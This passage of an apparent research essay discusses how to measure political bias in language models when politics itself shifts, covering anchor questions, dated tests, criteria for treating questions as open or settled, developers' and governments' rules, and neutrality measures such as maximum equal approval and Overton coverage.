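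Wachter and colleagues analysed refusals separately from answers that took a side, and found that ordinary models often avoided political questions rather than showing a lean. Separating them matters for measuring drift because a new version that refuses more often can appear to move towards the centre even if its remaining answers are the same.

A question has differential item functioning if people with the same underlying position answer it differently depending on their group, such as their country, ethnic group or survey year. To test for this, a researcher matches people across groups by their answers to other questions and checks whether the groups still answer this one differently. If they don't, the question has measurement invariance, meaning it measures the same thing in the same way in every group.

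Political questions often fail this test. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) found that the estimated gap in authoritarianism between racial groups depends on whether researchers correct for differences in how the questions work for each group. After the correction, authoritarianism was also more closely related to policy views. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) describes its assumption that questions work alike everywhere as "not exactly true". The researchers' check was weakest for social liberalism. They warn that if the assumption fails, no error message appears, and one country's public can look unusually divided. These studies compare groups and countries rather than years, but a survey from 1975 could differ from a present-day one in the same way.

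Matching people across years requires anchor questions, which the researcher assumes have kept their meaning. Much depends on that assumption. Suppose a test has two questions, A and B, both with α = 1. In 1995 a typical voter gives the right-coded answer half the time on each. In 2025 the typical voter still does so on A but gives the right-coded answer to B 73% of the time. A model gives the right-coded answer half the time on both questions in both years.

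If A is the anchor, the voter has not moved, and B's right-coded answer must have become easier to accept. If B is the anchor, the voter has moved one point to the right, and A must have changed.

| Position in 2025 (all started at 0) | A is the anchor | B is the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Typical voter | 0 | +1 |
| Unchanged model | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Gap between model and voter | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The gap between the model and the voter is the same with either anchor, so the tester can say that the model is now to the left of the voter. But the unchanged model seems to have moved left with one anchor and right with the other. The formula depends only on the difference between a position, θ, and a question's value, β, so adding 1 to every θ and every β would not change any predicted answer. NOMINATE, which uses long-serving legislators as anchors, has the same weakness.

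More anchors help only if they don't all change together. An American tester might use a question about inheritance tax, since progressives already favoured higher rates in the 1920s, but would avoid one about tariffs. The tester could leave out one anchor at a time and see whether the result holds. If the result depends on a single question, the tester can't tell from the data how far the public moved overall.

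A tester can check whether the model moved by asking the old and new versions the same question and comparing their answers, which is simpler than using any scale. The tester needs the anchors only to measure how the public moved.

### How to build a dated test

A test that separates changes in the model from changes in politics starts by recording each question's exact wording, language and date, along with the side each answer belonged to and the evidence for that. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) point out in *Same Model, Different Politics?* that studies of drift usually assume language makes no difference, which is why it should be recorded. Parliamentary votes are a convenient source of such questions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) uses motions from three parliaments, and the votes on each motion show where the parties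 stood when they voted.

The tester also has to keep old models, or at least their answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares answers collected from Grok 3 in February 2026 with those collected from Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its first answers. Under repeated pressure, it answered liberal users most readily. Grok 3 is no longer available, so the comparison was possible only because its February answers had been saved.

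Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, recommend asking models the same questions every day or week. Their project, AI Watchman, does this weekly for hundreds of topics. It found that GPT-5 refused requests about abortion more often in September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, and returned to normal a week later. The timing doesn't prove that the debate caused the increase, but an annual test would probably have missed it.

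A model's new answers have to be compared with new surveys of the public. A language model's estimate of public opinion is a poor substitute because it may be out of date. Phan and colleagues placed models on a scale built from Llama 3.3's simulations of the preferences of 38 politicians and party platforms. The scale places Mitt Romney at +9.5 and Donald Trump at +9.7, almost the same position, despite their disagreements over foreign policy and pensions. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the scale may not fully reflect current politics.

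To calculate an overall score, the tester needs to weight each issue, perhaps by its current importance to the public, as Anthropic has suggested. New weights alone can change the score, so the tester should also calculate it with the old weights.

The most useful step is to score every version of the model against the public of every year. Suppose the public again moves from −1 to +1, but now the model also moves, from −1 to 0.

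| | Earlier public (−1) | Later public (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Older model (−1) | 0 | −2 |
| Newer model (0) | +1 | −1 |

The columns show that the newer model is one point to the right of the older one, whichever public the tester uses. The rows show that the public moved two points to the right. An ordinary report would score the older model against the earlier public and the newer model against the later public, so the score would go from 0 to −1, as if the model had moved left. Separating the two movements works best for one issue at a time, where the tester can use the same question throughout and doesn't need to know what "left" means in general.

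Results for each issue also show changes that an average hides. In a preliminary run, Kaplan measured seven kinds of behaviour in retrained models. Two shifted clearly, but the overall score did not. Shifts in opposite directions on immigration and taxes could cancel out in the same way.

### Religion, meditation and vaccines in a dated test

One of Phan and colleagues' pairs is atheism and evangelicalism. American voting patterns put the two on opposite political sides in 2026, but religiosity had little connection with party in the early 1970s. If a model wrote more warmly about atheism than about evangelicalism, the test would record a bias against evangelical religion in either period, but that bias would have a clear political direction only in 2026. The tester should report the evidence for white and non-white evangelicals separately, because they vote so differently.

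Another pair treats meditation as left-coded and prayer as right-coded, but the evidence covers only prayer. Before using the pair, a tester should ask a sample of voters whether they meditate and how they vote. If meditators vote like everyone else, the pair measures a model's attitude to religion and should not count towards its political score. Phan and colleagues give the pair as much weight as gun control, but even if meditators lean left, its weight should probably be small, since few people choose a party because of meditation.

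None of the 50 pairs concerns vaccines, so a tester would have to add one. The survey question about requiring the measles vaccine for public school is a good choice because pollsters have asked it since 2016. Suppose an older model answers in favor of the requirement every time, while a newer one does so 70% of the time. The table shows how far each model is from each party's level of support.

| | Republicans in 2016 | Democrats in 2016 | Republicans in 2025 | Democrats in 2025 |
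|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the requirement | 79% | 83% | 52% | 86% |
| Older model's distance (100%) | 21 points | 17 points | 48 points | 14 points |
| Newer model's distance (70%) | 9 points | 13 points | 18 points | 16 points |

The older model was about equally far from both parties in 2016 and much closer to the Democrats in 2025, because Republicans had changed their views. The newer model was about equally far from both parties in 2025, but only because its answers differed from the older model's. Comparing the older model's score for 2016 with the newer model's score for 2025 would show almost no bias in either year, even though both the model's answers and Republicans' views had changed.

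## Which questions should a model treat as open, and when is one settled?

A test of political bias might include a question on whether schools should require the measles vaccine, but it would not include one on whether measles is contagious, although a few people deny that it is. Before a model can balance opposing views, someone has to decide which questions deserve balance. A question is open if the model should present several answers and settled if it should give one.

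Teachers have long had to choose whether to present one answer as correct or lay out several and let pupils decide. Philosophers of education have proposed criteria for this choice, and these apply fairly well to language models.

### When should a teacher take a side?

Under the behavioural criterion, a question is open if many people disagree about it. The Crick Report of 1998, which shaped citizenship lessons in England, similarly described controversial issues as those that commonly divide society. The criterion is easy to apply because it requires only an opinion poll. But the philosopher Robert Dearden objected in 1981 that it would let people make any question controversial by asserting a contrary opinion, however ignorant. If enough people believed the earth was flat, teachers would have to treat its shape as an open question.

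Dearden instead proposed an epistemic criterion, under which a question is controversial if people can hold contrary views on it without being unreasonable. Dearden used "reason" to mean the knowledge, critical standards and methods of checking that people have developed up to a given time. New evidence can therefore settle a question, but a change in opinion alone can't.

Michael Hand defended the epistemic criterion in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008). Hand thinks the central aim of education is to teach people to think rationally, which means fitting their beliefs to evidence and argument. A teacher who presents a well-supported answer as one option among several works against that aim. Hand applies this to moral questions as well as factual ones, and has argued that schools should teach that homosexuality is morally acceptable, because the arguments against it fail. Many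 religious parents disagree, but Hand doesn't think this makes the question open.

Under the political criterion, a moral question is settled if its answer follows from the public values of a liberal democracy, such as equal rights and freedom of speech. A teacher could then say that racial discrimination is wrong, but would have to leave open whether eating meat is. This keeps a state school from using its power to promote a moral view that citizens are free to reject. But public values can be bad, as they were in 1850, when American law protected slavery in 15 states.

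Most chatbot users are adults who came with a question, not children required to attend school, but Hand's argument still applies to them when they want to know what is true. The political criterion probably has more force for a chatbot than for a school, because voters can replace the people who run state schools, while most users have no say in what an AI company teaches its models about morality.

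### How issues pass between open and settled

Diana Hess, an American education researcher, describes in *Controversy in the Classroom* (2009) how issues "tip" from open to settled or back. Whether women should vote was an open question in the United States in 1900 and is now settled. Settled questions reopen less often. In 2000, most Americans would have said it was settled that torture is wrong, yet officials and commentators openly debated the question after the attacks of September 2001.

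An issue is hardest to teach while it is moving between open and settled, because people then disagree about whether there is still anything to discuss. In the years before the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, a teacher who held a debate on it might have seemed to question the dignity of gay pupils, while one who refused might have seemed to dismiss the beliefs of religious pupils. Neither choice was neutral, because one side wanted the question treated as open and the other wanted it treated as settled.

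In *The Political Classroom* (2015), Hess and the philosopher Paula McAvoy separate empirical questions, which evidence can answer, from policy questions. They would teach a policy question as open if it has traction in public life, for example because it is on ballots, before courts or in party platforms. This test resembles the behavioural criterion but relies on institutions instead of polls, so a small shift in opinion won't change whether a question counts as open. However, a party can open a question by adding it to its platform.

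### Factual, value and religious claims

When a political question combines facts with values, as the dispute over school vaccine rules does, a model can treat the factual part as settled and the rest as open. This avoids misinforming users about the facts or presenting a moral judgment as a finding.

Religions combine more kinds of claim than most policies do. The following examples are all claims that some Christians make.

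| Claim | Kind of claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The earth is less than 10,000 years old | Factual | Dating of rocks and meteorites, which gives about 4.5 billion years |
| Prayers by strangers help patients recover from heart surgery | Factual | Controlled trials |
| God exists | Metaphysical | Philosophical argument, since there is no agreed test |
| The rich have a duty to help the poor | Value | Moral argument |
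| Catholics regard the consecrated bread as the body of Christ | Description of a belief | The church's own teaching |

In 2006 the cardiologist Herbert Benson and colleagues reported a trial of prayer with 1,802 heart-surgery patients. Among patients who did not know whether strangers were praying for them, complications occurred in 52% of those who received prayers and 51% of those who did not. This is good evidence against the claim that strangers' prayers prevent complications after heart surgery. It is very weak evidence about whether God exists, because a believer can hold that God does not answer prayers for the sake of an experiment. The trial also didn't test whether prayer comforts the person praying.

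A model can contradict a factual claim that a religion makes without taking a position on the religion as a whole. It would have to present two sides on the age of the earth if it treated every religious question as open, and say whether God exists if it treated every one as scientific.

### Working rules in journalism and encyclopedias

In *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), a study of American reporting on Vietnam, the media scholar Daniel Hallin described how journalists make this choice. He distinguished a sphere of consensus, where journalists feel free to endorse shared values, from a sphere of legitimate controversy, where they report both sides. They ignore or condemn views in a third sphere, deviance. Support for the war began in the sphere of consensus. Reporters gave critics more space once members of Congress and officials disagreed among themselves, so that split largely determined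 when the question became open.

Hallin was describing what journalists do, not recommending it. If a model learned from newspapers which questions are controversial, it would probably learn this habit too, and treat a question as open when leading politicians disagreed about it, whatever the evidence.

The BBC must follow an explicit rule of "due impartiality". Its editorial guidelines define "due" as adequate and appropriate to the output, which depends on the subject, the type of programme and what audiences expect. To decide whether a subject is controversial, editors consider how much public and political contention it attracts and whether it concerns matters of fact or opinion. The guidelines do not require neutrality about fundamental democratic principles such as the right to vote. The rule thus combines all three of the philosophers' criteria and leaves editors to weigh them.

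The BBC's coverage of climate change shows an issue moving from open to settled under such a rule. In August 2017 a BBC radio programme interviewed Nigel Lawson, a former finance minister and climate change sceptic, who wrongly said that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous ten years. The regulator Ofcom later ruled that the programme had not challenged Lawson's claims enough. In 2018 the BBC told its journalists that they did not need a "denier" to balance a report on climate change. Reports on what governments should do about climate change still needed balance.

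Under Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, editors should represent all significant views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. This is called "due weight", and it does not depend on how popular a view is with the public. An article on a scientific subject may leave out a view that a tiny minority holds, even if that minority is loud.

In 2006 Wikipedia's arbitration committee, which rules on disputes between editors, set out when articles may call a subject pseudoscience. It said they may do so for theories such as astrology, which have a following but which scientists generally consider pseudoscience. Psychoanalysis has a substantial following too, but some critics call it pseudoscience. The committee thought articles could report that criticism but should not generally call psychoanalysis pseudoscience themselves.

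If a view's weight is measured by the sources that support it, people will argue about which sources to count. Wikipedia's editors decided in 2017 that the *Daily Mail*, a conservative British newspaper, was generally unreliable. Critics including Elon Musk accuse Wikipedia of favouring the left and, according to Brookings, call it "Wokeipedia". The editors could judge every source correctly and still face this accusation if one side has more unreliable sources at a given time.

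### What the developers' rules require

AI developers have written similar rules into their guidance. Anthropic wants Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". This sounds like the behavioural criterion, but which questions count as open depends on whose consensus is meant. For empirical questions it is presumably researchers' consensus. Moral questions have no comparable group of experts, so it may be the public's, in one country or in all of them.

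Taken literally, the moral half of the rule would have required balance on slavery in 1850, when Americans had no moral consensus about it. The epistemic criterion might not have required balance, because abolitionists had already published their arguments and a careful reader could have found the case for slavery unreasonable, even though millions accepted it.

Anthropic has also trained Claude on short descriptions of character traits, some of which identify open questions differently. In one, Claude avoids strong partisan stances on complex issues where "reasonable people can disagree", which is close to Dearden's criterion. Another lists subjects on which Claude should not offer opinions, including abortion rights, gun control, immigration and social justice, but not tariffs or vaccines. These are only examples, but a model trained on them has had more practice at recognising some disputes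 than others.

OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" and the user hasn't asked for a single side. The published definition includes no criteria for deciding which viewpoints are legitimate. OpenAI also doesn't count factual disagreement as dismissing a user's view, so a model may tell a user that a claim is false without penalty. A grader therefore has to distinguish fact from political opinion in each answer.

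Chatbots don't always follow these principles. In Brookings' quizzes, most chatbots took positions on disputed policies after some prodding. But when asked to rate the Democrats and the Republicans from 0 to 100, nearly all gave both parties 50 or declined. Many people would consider a policy such as legal abortion at least as contested as the merits of a party. The chatbots' neutrality seems to have depended more on whether a question named a party than on how much people disagreed about it.

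OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), under the new version a model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It should also not tailor its answers to what users seem to want to hear, so a user who mentions going to church should presumably get the same account of evolution as anyone else.

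An earlier update, in August, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. For example, a parent who asks which vaccine causes autism treats it as settled that one does, though the evidence contradicts this.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new Model Spec similar in substance to the old one. The main new criticism is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Questions that are shifting between open and settled are hard cases.

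Mowshowitz quotes a passage that warns against a model privately deciding "what future society should choose". The passage is about how models interpret instructions, but the same reasoning applies to political balance. A model in 1995 might have correctly predicted that most Americans would come to support same-sex marriage, but that prediction would not have been a reason to treat the question as already settled.

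Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's general guidance for Claude, that it is "likely that aspects of our current thinking will later look misguided". They describe good values as care and practical wisdom rather than a fixed list of correct positions. According to *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, the document has a short list of absolute prohibitions, on matters such as weapons of mass destruction, but otherwise mostly avoids taking a stand on specific values. That leaves more to the model's judgment, including whether reasonable people still disagree about something.

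### Religion and tarot in the developers' rules

A user may also ask about a practice without asking whether it works. Under Claude's constitution, a model asked what a tarot card means can simply explain it, because the context shows that the answer describes tarot rather than endorsing it. The user can still ask directly whether tarot predicts anything. The constitution calls for more care where such an answer could do harm, as with alternative medicine.

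The same approach works for religion. A model can explain what Ramadan means to Muslims, or how a Baptist would interpret a verse, without endorsing or disputing the belief. The approach also holds up well over time, since a tarot card's traditional meaning doesn't change when a different party's voters start consulting tarot readers. But if the user asks whether the belief is true, the model still has to decide whether to treat that question as open or settled.

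An example in the October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) separates criticism of a practice from criticism of the religion of people who support it. A user asks for a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy", which aims to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity, is outdated and harmful. The approved answer reports that major medical bodies have found it to lack scientific validity, and adds that the criticism does not condemn any religion or group. The user asked for one side, so the example doesn't show how the model should answer a neutral question, though a note beside it allows models to criticise pseudoscientific practices.

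### The American order on "woke AI"

Governments can also declare which ideas are contested. The July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

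According to Brookings, the order's examples of DEI include "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality, systemic racism, and discrimination on the basis of race or sex. Intersectionality is the idea that forms of disadvantage, such as those based on race and sex, combine to produce distinct effects.

Discrimination is conduct that a model could engage in, while unconscious bias is a hypothesis in psychology. Many experiments find that people are quicker to associate negative words with some groups than with others, but a 2019 review of 492 studies by the psychologist Patrick Forscher and colleagues found little evidence that changing these associations changes behaviour. Under the epistemic criterion, unconscious bias is therefore a partly open empirical question. A truthful model would report both findings, and calling the concept a dogma would be as misleading as calling it proven.

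Every concept on the list is associated with the left in the United States in 2025. The general principle forbids partisan judgments of any kind, but its examples show contractors which departures most concern the government. The list is also recent. In October 2023, President Biden ordered agencies to guard against discrimination by AI systems, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A contractor that followed the government's view of what was settled would have had to change course within two years.

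In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, told agencies how to carry out the order. They had to write both principles into their contracts for language models and update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. Vendors have to supply documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of how the model works, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The order itself lets the government charge a vendor the cost of removing a model if it ends the contract because of a violation.

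These instructions are mostly about disclosure. They don't include an official list of questions and correct answers, so an agency still has to judge whether an answer is a truthful report or an ideological one. That gives vendors some room to rely on evidence. It also means the standard in practice could shift with the officials who apply it, even if the rules don't change.

### Four questions under three criteria

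The criteria produce different results for questions about religion, secular spirituality, pseudoscience and health policy. The table shows the results for one question of each kind, for the United States in 2026.

| Question | Behavioural: do many people disagree? | Epistemic: does reasonable disagreement survive the evidence? | Political: do public values leave it undecided? |
|---|---|---|---|
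| Does God exist? | Yes, so open | Yes, so open | Yes, so open |
| Does meditation reduce anxiety? | Apparently not much, so close to settled | Mostly not: a modest benefit is well supported | Does not apply to a factual question |
| Does astrology predict character? | Yes, so open | No, so settled: it does not | Does not apply to a factual question |
| Should school vaccination be compulsory? | Yes, so open | On values yes, on the main medical facts no | Yes, so open |

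The existence of God is now an open question under every criterion. In 1697 the Scottish authorities hanged a student, Thomas Aikenhead, for blasphemy. Hardly anyone in Scotland publicly denied God's existence at the time, and the state's official values were Christian, so both the behavioural and the political criteria would have classed the question as settled. The behavioural result would have been worthless, since the law punished people for disagreeing.

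Expert opinion doesn't settle whether God exists either. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers, about 67% accepted or leaned towards atheism and 19% theism. But in a similar survey in 2009, about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion favoured theism. The specialists know the arguments best, but many of them probably chose the field because they were already religious. If a model treated either group as the relevant experts, that choice would determine its answer.

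In the 1970s there were few good trials of meditation, so a reasonable person could have believed or doubted that it reduced anxiety. In 2014 Madhav Goyal and colleagues reviewed 47 trials with 3,515 participants and found moderate evidence that mindfulness programmes reduce anxiety, with an effect of 0.38 standard deviations after about eight weeks. They found no evidence that meditation worked better than other active treatments such as exercise or drugs. A model in 2026 can therefore treat it as settled that meditation has a modest average benefit, but not that it is the best treatment.

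Whether astrology works is an open question by the behavioural criterion, because roughly a quarter of Americans believe in it, but a settled one by the epistemic criterion, because astrologers have failed fair tests. In a 1985 experiment by the physicist Shawn Carlson, astrologers tried to pick which of three personality profiles matched a person's birth chart. They had expected to be right at least half the time but were right about a third of the time, which is no better than guessing.

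By Dearden's definition, whether astrology works was still an open question in 1600, because people had not yet developed the methods that would settle it. Universities had taught astrology as part of medicine, and the astronomer Johannes Kepler cast horoscopes, though he criticised much of the practice. Astrology didn't work any better then, but what people could reasonably believe about it has since changed.

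Under the behavioural criterion, whether a question is open depends on the cutoff for dissent as well as the date. The question about compulsory vaccination changed fastest. If a tester calls a question open when at least a quarter of either party dissents, whether schools should require the measles vaccine was settled in 2016 but open by 2025, because Republican support had fallen. With a 15% cutoff, it was open in both years.

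The epistemic criterion gives the same result for both years. The medical evidence for the vaccine was strong throughout, but reasonable people could still disagree about how much to limit parents' choice. American public values also leave the policy open. The Supreme Court ruled in 1905 that states may compel vaccination, but not that they must. England has had both policies, making smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in 1853 and ending compulsion in the 1940s.

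### Who decides that a question is settled?

The epistemic criterion handles these four cases best, but it requires someone to judge what is reasonable, and that judge may be mistaken or partisan. The conversion therapy example relies on the authority of major medical bodies, but the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. A chatbot that deferred to such bodies in 1970 would have told gay users that they were ill and presented this as settled science.

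A consensus can also form too early for political reasons. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made, a view many people associated with Donald Trump and his supporters. It dropped the policy that May, after President Biden ordered American intelligence agencies to investigate whether the virus had come from a laboratory. The evidence had hardly changed in those three months. The question had probably been open all along, but its association with one party had made it seem less respectable.

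A single person may also decide whether a question is settled. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk called this idiotic and promised a fix. Brookings reports that a new version the next day named low birth rates instead. The question depends heavily on values and has no agreed answer, but both versions answered it as if it were settled.

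Falling back on the behavioural criterion would give this power to anyone who can keep a dispute going. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that doubt was the company's product, because it was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind. If public disagreement alone could make a question open, companies could pay to keep open the question of whether smoking is harmful.

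A model should judge whether a question is settled by looking at the evidence rather than at declarations of consensus. In a study published in 1957, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker gave personality tests to 30 gay and 30 straight men, and experts could not tell from the results which men were gay. A model in 1970 that reported the official classification of homosexuality as a mental disorder, and also how little evidence supported it, would have served its users better than one that cited the classification alone. This approach requires a model to be good at judging research, which is harder than deferring to authority. A model could also wrongly reject a sound consensus, so it should need strong evidence before contradicting one.

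If a careful model treats 200 questions as settled and each answer has a 95% chance of being right, about 10 of them will probably be wrong. Errors spread across both political sides would be ordinary mistakes, but if nine of the ten favoured the same party, the model would probably have been applying a lower standard of evidence to claims that suited that party.

Nobody can count these errors until later evidence reveals them, but a tester can check now whether a model applies the same standard of evidence to different questions. Many environmental groups dispute the safety of approved genetically modified crops, although a 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no evidence that eating them is riskier than eating conventional crops. If a model calls the safety of the measles vaccine settled but presents the safety of these crops as an even debate,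 the tester can check whether the evidence for the two differs enough to justify the different treatment.

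## Can neutrality be defined without a fixed left and right?

An answer to an open question has to be neutral between particular groups of people. Most tests of political bias define those groups by party or by a left-right scale, so a model's score can change when a party reverses its position on tariffs. Several recent definitions of neutrality instead group people by their views on the question itself. For tariffs, the groups are those who favour them and those who oppose them, whichever party they vote for.

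A simpler way to avoid the left-right scale would be to require a model to leave its users' opinions unchanged. In an early 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues, political conversations with several models shifted people's voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points, although nobody had told the models to persuade. But the Center for Human-Compatible AI rejects the requirement, because a model trained not to change opinions would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind.

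### Maximum equal approval

The centre's alternative is maximum equal approval, which Stray and colleagues define formally. For a prompt x and an answer y, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' approval, each from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, P(x), if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the most evenly balanced one on the frontier:

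y* = arg min f(s₁(x, y), s₂(x, y)), for y in P(x),

where f measures imbalance, for example as the gap |s₁ − s₂|.

Suppose a user asks whether schools should require the measles vaccine, and a tester shows four answers to supporters and opponents of the requirement. The scores are invented.

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: argues for the requirement | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
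| B: gives both cases, parents' rights first | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| C: gives both cases, the risk to other children first | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| D: declines to discuss it | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

D has no approval gap, but both sides prefer B and C to it, so it is not on the frontier. A model therefore can't qualify as neutral by displeasing everyone equally. The other three answers are on the frontier, because switching from any of them to another answer would lower at least one side's approval. B has the smallest gap of the three, so it is the neutral answer.

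A tester could instead compare the answers by their scores from the less satisfied side and choose the highest. That would be C, at 0.64, rather than B, at 0.62. With enough answers to choose from, the tester would make the same choice under both rules, provided that small changes in wording change approval only slightly. Some answer between B and C would then get the same score from both sides, perhaps 0.65.

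Equal approval is different from majority approval. If 80% of people were on one side, an answer that pleased all of them and nobody else would have 80% approval but would be far from neutral. *Bridging Systems* (2023) draws the same distinction for "diverse approval", the wider idea of looking for content that people in opposing groups approve of.

Critics of formal equality, such as the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, argue that treating unequal groups alike preserves the existing imbalance of power. Stray and colleagues reply that the weaker side is often a minority, and that equal approval gives a minority more influence than its numbers would. They add that people often disagree about which side is more powerful.

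### The PARETO study

In May 2026, Stray and colleagues published PARETO, a dataset for testing their definition on 20 disputed American policy issues, including abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy. They defined the sides of each issue by people's answers to one question, closely based on established poll questions. On the death penalty, for example, the sides are people who favour it for murder and people who oppose it.

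For each issue they took ten questions, nearly all from the discussion site Reddit, ranging from neutral to strongly charged in either direction. They collected eight answers to each question, 1,600 in all. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph of the same length.

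The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each stated their position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model wrote it. They then rated how much they agreed with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response", which produced 208,152 ratings. On the scale, 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing and 0.75 means agreeing. The last column of the table shows how often each kind of answer came closest to maximum equal approval.

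| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% of issues |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
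| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |

People who disagreed about a policy could thus approve of the same answer, though their approval was fairly lukewarm, averaging just below "agree". Each side's approval was only 0.06 lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued that side's case. The drop was much larger on a few issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on shifting money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

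The default answers were at a disadvantage because nobody had asked those models to present both sides, so the comparison is better evidence about which instructions work than about which company's model is most neutral.

Grok's results show why it helps to define sides by issue. Its default answer was on the frontier for only one issue in 20, yet a left-right average would make it look the most neutral of the five models, with a gap of only 0.01. It did better with the liberal side on abortion and a universal basic income, and with the conservative side on deportation and taxing the wealthy, so its leanings largely cancelled out.

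The other models' defaults leaned liberal on average, but on school vouchers and hate speech, most defaults got more approval from the conservative side. On hate speech, that side is the people who think the First Amendment should protect it. The Supreme Court has repeatedly ruled that it does, so people on that side may approve of an answer that only reports the law.

Participants' own views also did not fit well on a single scale. More than half took a mix of liberal and conservative positions on their four issues, and positions on labour unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to the main liberal-conservative division.

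### How many views an answer represents

The Overton window is the range of views that a society treats as acceptable to voice at a given time. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, propose that an answer should represent every view in the window. For a question x with a set of views W(x), they define

coverage = (number of views in W(x) that the answer represents) / (number of views in W(x)).

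A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. The views came from 1,208 Americans, who each received three questions from a set of 60. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented their view. A program then grouped people who had voted alike. Each group counts as one viewpoint, and an answer represents that viewpoint if the group's average rating of the answer is at least 4.

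The researchers therefore don't have to decide in advance what the sides are or how many to include. On gun control, they found six viewpoints. An answer that represented two of them would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. If 61% of participants held one of those views and 5% held the other, weighting coverage by group size would give about 0.66.

The eight models, all now old, had OvertonScores between 0.35 and 0.41 after adjusting for question difficulty. Counting a view as represented if any of the eight represented it would raise the score to only 0.69. The models also often missed the most common view. Their weighted scores averaged 0.48, while a model that represented only the largest group's view on each question would score 0.52.

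Only 15 of the 60 questions came from a political test. The others were about subjects such as work, family and religion, and included "Do you believe in God?" and "Is there life after death?" A tester can therefore check whether a model's answer represents believers, atheists and people in between without deciding which group is on the left.

A model can seem neutral and still represent few people, for instance by giving one bland, centrist view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with the slant that readers perceived in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study. Models that represented more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. But the comparison included only seven models, so a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

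### The range of positions a model will voice

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, measured the range of positions that models will argue for on request. Their abstract reports an audit of 28 models, but their results list 27. Each model took on eight extreme political personas, such as a left-wing authoritarian, and wrote short essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated how much each essay agreed with its statement. The positions a model reached marked the edges of its "Overton window", and the window's size is the share of the Compass inside those edges.

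The windows ranged from 0.3% of the Compass for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model with a wide window could still lean to one side by default. GPT-5 mini's window covered 62.5%, but without a persona the model scored −6.2 on economics and −6.3 on social questions, well into the left-libertarian quarter. Few models reached the authoritarian positions or the one that combines free markets with social liberalism. The latter position is an ordinary libertarian view, so the models may have played that persona badly rather than refused it.

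This method keeps the Compass's fixed axes, so it doesn't replace left and right. If the two American parties swapped positions on trade, a model's window would not move or change size. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi call their results a snapshot and recommend repeating the study over time.

### What each kind of political change does

Maximum equal approval on a single issue still works if left and right swap positions. If they swapped on tariffs, the tester would still compare people who favour tariffs with people who oppose them. But each group would contain different people, who might want different arguments. Supporters of tariffs in 1993 might have approved of an answer about union jobs, while supporters in 2025 might object that the same answer left out national security.

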